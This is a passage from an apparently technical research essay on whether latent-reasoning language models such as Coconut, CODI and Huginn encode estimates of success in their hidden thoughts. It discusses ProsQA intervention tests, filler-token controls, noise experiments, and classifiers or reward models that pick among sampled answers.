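| Change a thought so that one candidate rises | The final answer follows | The next written name follows, but the answer need not |

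Deleting a distant arrow is a strict test of the value reading because the deleted sentence doesn't mention fompus, so a model would have to look three arrows ahead to notice the difference. Deleting "Every brimpus is a lempus" instead is also worthwhile. Terpus should then fall to 0 under both readings, so a model that still preferred terpus would be relying on some local cue, such as how often a name appears. For the same reason, the added route needs a control in which the two new sentences lead to a category that the question doesn't name.

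There appears to be no published version of either edit, although both only require changing the text of a puzzle. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* comes with public checkpoints of Coconut, CODI and their controls on ProsQA, for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, so the models needed for these tests are available.

In the same paper's filler-token test, the researchers took ProsQA puzzles with at least two candidates and measured the probability of each candidate after "Every". The candidates were Tom's children after one thought, his grandchildren after two, and so on. The averages come from 439 to 486 puzzles for up to three thoughts, and from 182 for four. In Coconut on GPT-2, correct candidates became more probable with each thought, and the distribution became less spread out. The model with filler tokens showed the same pattern, even though it never feeds a hidden state back. On Llama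 3.2 1B, the filler-token model's pattern was arguably clearer than Coconut's.

A GPT-2 version of Coconut that kept revisiting other stages of the curriculum showed the opposite pattern, giving high probabilities to candidates near the root and lower ones at greater depth. This model has the same loop as ordinary Coconut, so the pattern depends more on the training schedule than on the loop. That favours the next-step reading. It doesn't rule out value estimates, because a model with filler tokens could also compute values within its layers. But because the pattern also appears without fed-back thoughts, it can't be evidence that those thoughts carry out a search.

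The rise in probability may not even reflect better judgement. The combined probability of all the candidates closely tracked the probability of the correct ones. If the combined probability rises from 0.40 to 0.90 and correct candidates have 95% of it throughout, their probability rises from 0.38 to 0.86. The model is then more likely to name a node at that depth, but no better at telling good candidates from bad. We would expect this from a model that was last trained to write the early steps many epochs ago.

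### Changing a candidate inside a thought

To make a latent thought favor fompus over terpus when decoded, a researcher could add a positive multiple of fompus's output-matrix row minus terpus's, then let the model continue. This would be easier in a model that gives each node its own token, since real ProsQA names take several. As a control, the researcher could move the thought the same distance in a random direction.

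ProsQA makes the result hard to interpret. Tom can't reach scrompus by any route, so raising the weight on fompus shouldn't make the model answer "scrompus". At most, it should make the model less certain of "lempus". A better test would use puzzles the model gets wrong and raise the weight on the correct candidate. If the model uses these weights to choose its route, it should then solve more of the puzzles than after a random change of the same size.

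Published interventions come close to this test but don't quite match it. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes replacing a thought with the embedding of its most probable token, using a random shift of equal size as the control. This keeps only the leading candidate, so it tests whether the rest of the thought matters, not whether the answer would follow a different candidate. The amplification experiment in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* changed directions that affected the loss, but did not target a particular candidate to raise. The patching study of CODI replaced one intermediate result with another in arithmetic and sometimes got the predicted answer, but an intermediate result isn't an estimate of success.

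Results with random noise suggest the test would probably fail on ProsQA. After latent reasoning had finished, *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* added noise roughly a hundred times as large as the latent thought, then let the model answer.

| Model and method | ProsQA, before → after, % | GSM8K, before → after, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 97.8 → 89.0 | 34.1 → 3.8 |
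| GPT-2, CODI | 80.8 → 80.8 | 43.6 → 8.9 |
| GPT-2, CoLaR | 77.5 → 46.8 | 18.4 → 2.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Coconut | 99.4 → 99.4 | 37.0 → 20.6 |

If most ProsQA answers stay the same after this, a small increase in one candidate is unlikely to change many of them. CoLaR, which trains latent thoughts to match averages of several written tokens, falls to about the level of guessing on ProsQA. A model trained this way would suit the test better because its answers depend on its thoughts. For Coconut and CODI, arithmetic would also be a better task than ProsQA.

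### Another explanation of the height result

Hao and colleagues think Coconut's evaluations are clearer for nodes near a leaf because less of the graph remains to be explored from them. But the two categories named in a ProsQA question are always leaves, so nodes near a leaf also tend to be close to a name in the question. The model could identify brimpus as a good candidate from one sentence, "Every brimpus is a lempus", by matching its last word to the question.

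This shortcut never gives a wrong answer on Tom's descendants, because Tom can't reach scrompus and so neither can any node he can reach. Any candidate with a sentence connecting it to one of the two named categories must therefore be correct. Candidates further away have no such sentence, so the model would have to guess, and its probabilities would look ambiguous. This would produce the relationship with height that Hao and colleagues observed, without any search beyond a single arrow.

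We could separate the explanations by comparing nodes with the same height but different distances to the target. In the fuller puzzle, terpus has a height of 1 by the shortest-distance definition, but lempus is two arrows away. Terpus is also the only correct candidate after one thought, so a perfect model should favour it under both the value reading and the next-step reading. If the model relies on height, it should judge terpus as clearly as a node with a direct arrow to lempus, whereas it should do worse on terpus if it matches names. Hao and colleagues' plot groups nodes only by height, so it can't show which explanation is right.

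Some indirect evidence supports matching. *The Illusion of Superposition?* found that Coconut's thoughts ranked the final answer above the other names from the start, so the model may already have a target to match. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* shows one ProsQA example in which Coconut's ten strongest relevant attention weights all went to the question rather than its thoughts while it wrote the answer. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* also found that on ProsQA, GPT-2 with Coconut largely ignored its latent thoughts at the answer position. Attention weights are weak evidence of what a model uses, but here they agree with the results from removing the thoughts.

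*Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* found a different pattern when it projected latent thoughts onto the vocabulary. Nodes deeper in the graph tended to gain support at later thoughts, with a rank correlation of 0.833. That looks more like the model progressing along a path than finding the answer at the start. But this pattern could also come from the curriculum, which trains the model to name deeper nodes after more thoughts.

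The same analysis counted changes in the leading candidate after the correct answer first took the lead. The correction rate was 16.1% and the reversal rate was 15.6%. If later thoughts were improving the model's estimates, corrections should clearly outnumber reversals. The similar rates suggest that many of these late changes add little useful information, although the final thoughts may matter less once the model has settled on its answer elsewhere.

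### Predicting success from Huginn's latent states

A researcher can train a classifier to predict success instead of interpreting next-word probabilities as values. Du, Dong and Ning (2025) did this in *Latent Thinking Optimization* with the looped model Huginn, whose random starting state gives a different sequence of latent states each time it runs on the same question. They sampled five sequences and answers per training problem, labelled each sequence by whether its answer was correct, and trained a small sequence classifier to predict this label from the latent states.

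With enough of Huginn's 32 passes as input, the classifier reached an AUC close to 1.0 on SVAMP, which contains simple arithmetic word problems, and about 0.8 on MBPP, which contains programming tasks. It did fairly well with only the first few passes and improved with more before levelling off. However, each latent state in this experiment covers every token of the answer, so the classifier judges a finished answer, which is easier than predicting whether an unfinished one will succeed.

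Du and colleagues then used the classifier's score $r$ to choose among $N$ sampled sequences. Their procedure picks a sequence at random and accepts it with probability

$$\phi_i = \exp\!\left(\frac{r_i - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score in the sample. With $\beta = 0.2$, a sequence that scores 0.9 is always accepted if it is the best, and one that scores 0.5 is accepted about 14% of the time. A larger $\beta$ keeps the choice closer to Huginn's ordinary behaviour, which limits the damage when the classifier is wrong. The model's weights never change.

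| Accuracy of Huginn, % | One sample | Most common answer | Choice by classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 32.6 | 33.3 | 38.5 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 51.7 | 51.1 | 53.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 50.0 | 50.4 | 51.7 |
| MBPP (programming) | 27.8 | 28.8 | 29.9 |

The gain on SVAMP is surprisingly small for a classifier with an AUC close to 1.0, probably because the AUC is calculated across answers to different problems, while the selection procedure compares answers to the same problem. Suppose Huginn always solves half the problems and always fails the other half. A classifier that identified the hard problems would have an AUC of 1, but using it to choose among samples would not improve accuracy. Taking the most common answer also made little difference, which is consistent with Huginn's samples for a given problem mostly agreeing. Reporting the AUC separately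 for problems with both right and wrong answers would show how well the classifier evaluates the reasoning itself.

The classifier also worked across subjects. One trained only on CommonsenseQA improved Huginn's results on all three arithmetic datasets, and one trained on every dataset did about as well as the specialised versions. Du and colleagues see this as a sign that the states show similar patterns of good reasoning across subjects. In their examples, correct sequences were more compact than incorrect ones and tended to converge on consistent paths. A classifier could therefore transfer by detecting whether the state has settled, without evaluating any particular step.

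They also applied the method to ordinary models that produce their output as written tokens, using the hidden states from successive layers in place of Huginn's passes. The gains were larger than with Huginn. On GSM8K, Llama 2 7B rose from 22.3% to 38.9%, while picking the most common answer gave 27.5%. Mistral 7B rose from 36.8% to 56.5%, while picking the most common answer gave 52.9%. Since the most common answer was already much better than a single sample, these models' samples must have varied more than Huginn's, giving the classifier more to choose from. The results show that the hidden states of ordinary models also contain information about correctness, although this experiment doesn't track it from one written step to the next.

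### Reward models for Coconut

Wang, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning*, trained similar classifiers, called reward models, on Coconut's own latent thoughts, using GPT-2 on GSM8K. Because Coconut's thoughts don't vary between runs, they added variation with dropout, which randomly sets some of the network's internal numbers to zero. They kept dropout on during latent reasoning and turned it off while the model wrote the answer.

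Their training labels are the sampled values described above, applied to latent thoughts. From each thought $h_i$, they generated ten completions with answers $a_1, \dots, a_{10}$ and compared them with the correct answer $a^*$:

$$y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

The hard label is 1 if any of the ten answers is right. This is lenient, because a thought with only a 10% chance of success would get a positive label 65% of the time. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model for individual thoughts on both labels, and another for whole solutions, then used each to choose among 16 sampled answers.

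| How the answer is chosen | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| One sample | 31.1 |
| Answer with the highest model probability | 31.4 |
| Most common answer | 32.2 |
| Reward model for whole solutions | 32.4 |
| Reward model for thoughts, soft label | 32.4 |
| Reward model for thoughts, hard label | 33.4 |
| Perfect choice | 42.6 |

The best reward model achieves about a fifth of the possible gain. Choosing by the model's own probabilities achieves almost none of it, which Wang and colleagues attribute to poor calibration. This is a further reason to doubt that Coconut's probabilities track success, although the probabilities tested here are of final answers in arithmetic rather than next steps in ProsQA.

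Wang and colleagues attribute the weak results to the similarity between correct and incorrect thoughts. Coconut's loss applies only to text, so nothing in training pushes correct and incorrect thoughts apart. The two groups were almost equal in sparsity and in how evenly they used the available dimensions, and they overlapped completely in a two-dimensional map. But these comparisons can miss a clear difference. If every correct thought were (5, 1) and every incorrect one (5, −1), all the vectors would have the same length and sparsity, but the sign of the second number would separate the two groups perfectly.

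The reward models did find some information about correctness. The one for whole solutions accepted 76% of correct solutions and rejected 73% of incorrect ones. These rates add up to 149%, whereas guessing would give 100%. Only 39% of the solutions it accepted were correct, mainly because only 18% of the test solutions were correct. As with Huginn, some of this success may come from recognising hard problems, which doesn't help choose among answers to the same problem.

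The training data may have contributed too. Five samples gave an average of 1.32 distinct answers on the training problems and 1.86 on the test problems. Coconut was more consistent on the training problems because it had already trained on them, so the reward models were trained on fewer of the disagreements that they were later used to resolve. Training the reward models on problems that Coconut had never seen would show how much this matters.

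### Predicting success and steering by it

If a classifier can predict success from a model's hidden states, those states contain information about success, but the model may have no mechanism that uses it. For example, a state that records how many steps a problem needs would help to predict failure, because longer problems are harder. The classifier learns from the researcher's labels to connect the number of steps with failure, but the model might use that number only to keep track of the calculation.

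The gains in Huginn's accuracy, almost six points on GSM8K, are evidence that the model doesn't make full use of this information. A separate program compares the scores and selects an answer, and Huginn never receives the scores. If Huginn had already been steering towards the states with the highest chance of success, choosing among its samples afterwards would have added little.

To show that a model uses an estimate of success to choose between candidates, a researcher would need a classifier that distinguishes candidates within the same problem, and would then need to change the thought along the direction the classifier uses. If lowering the estimate for terpus made the model switch to fompus, and an equally large random change did not, the model would be using the estimate to choose. The change should leave the names themselves unchanged, because a model that follows only its next-step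 preferences would also switch to fompus if the change made that name more likely.
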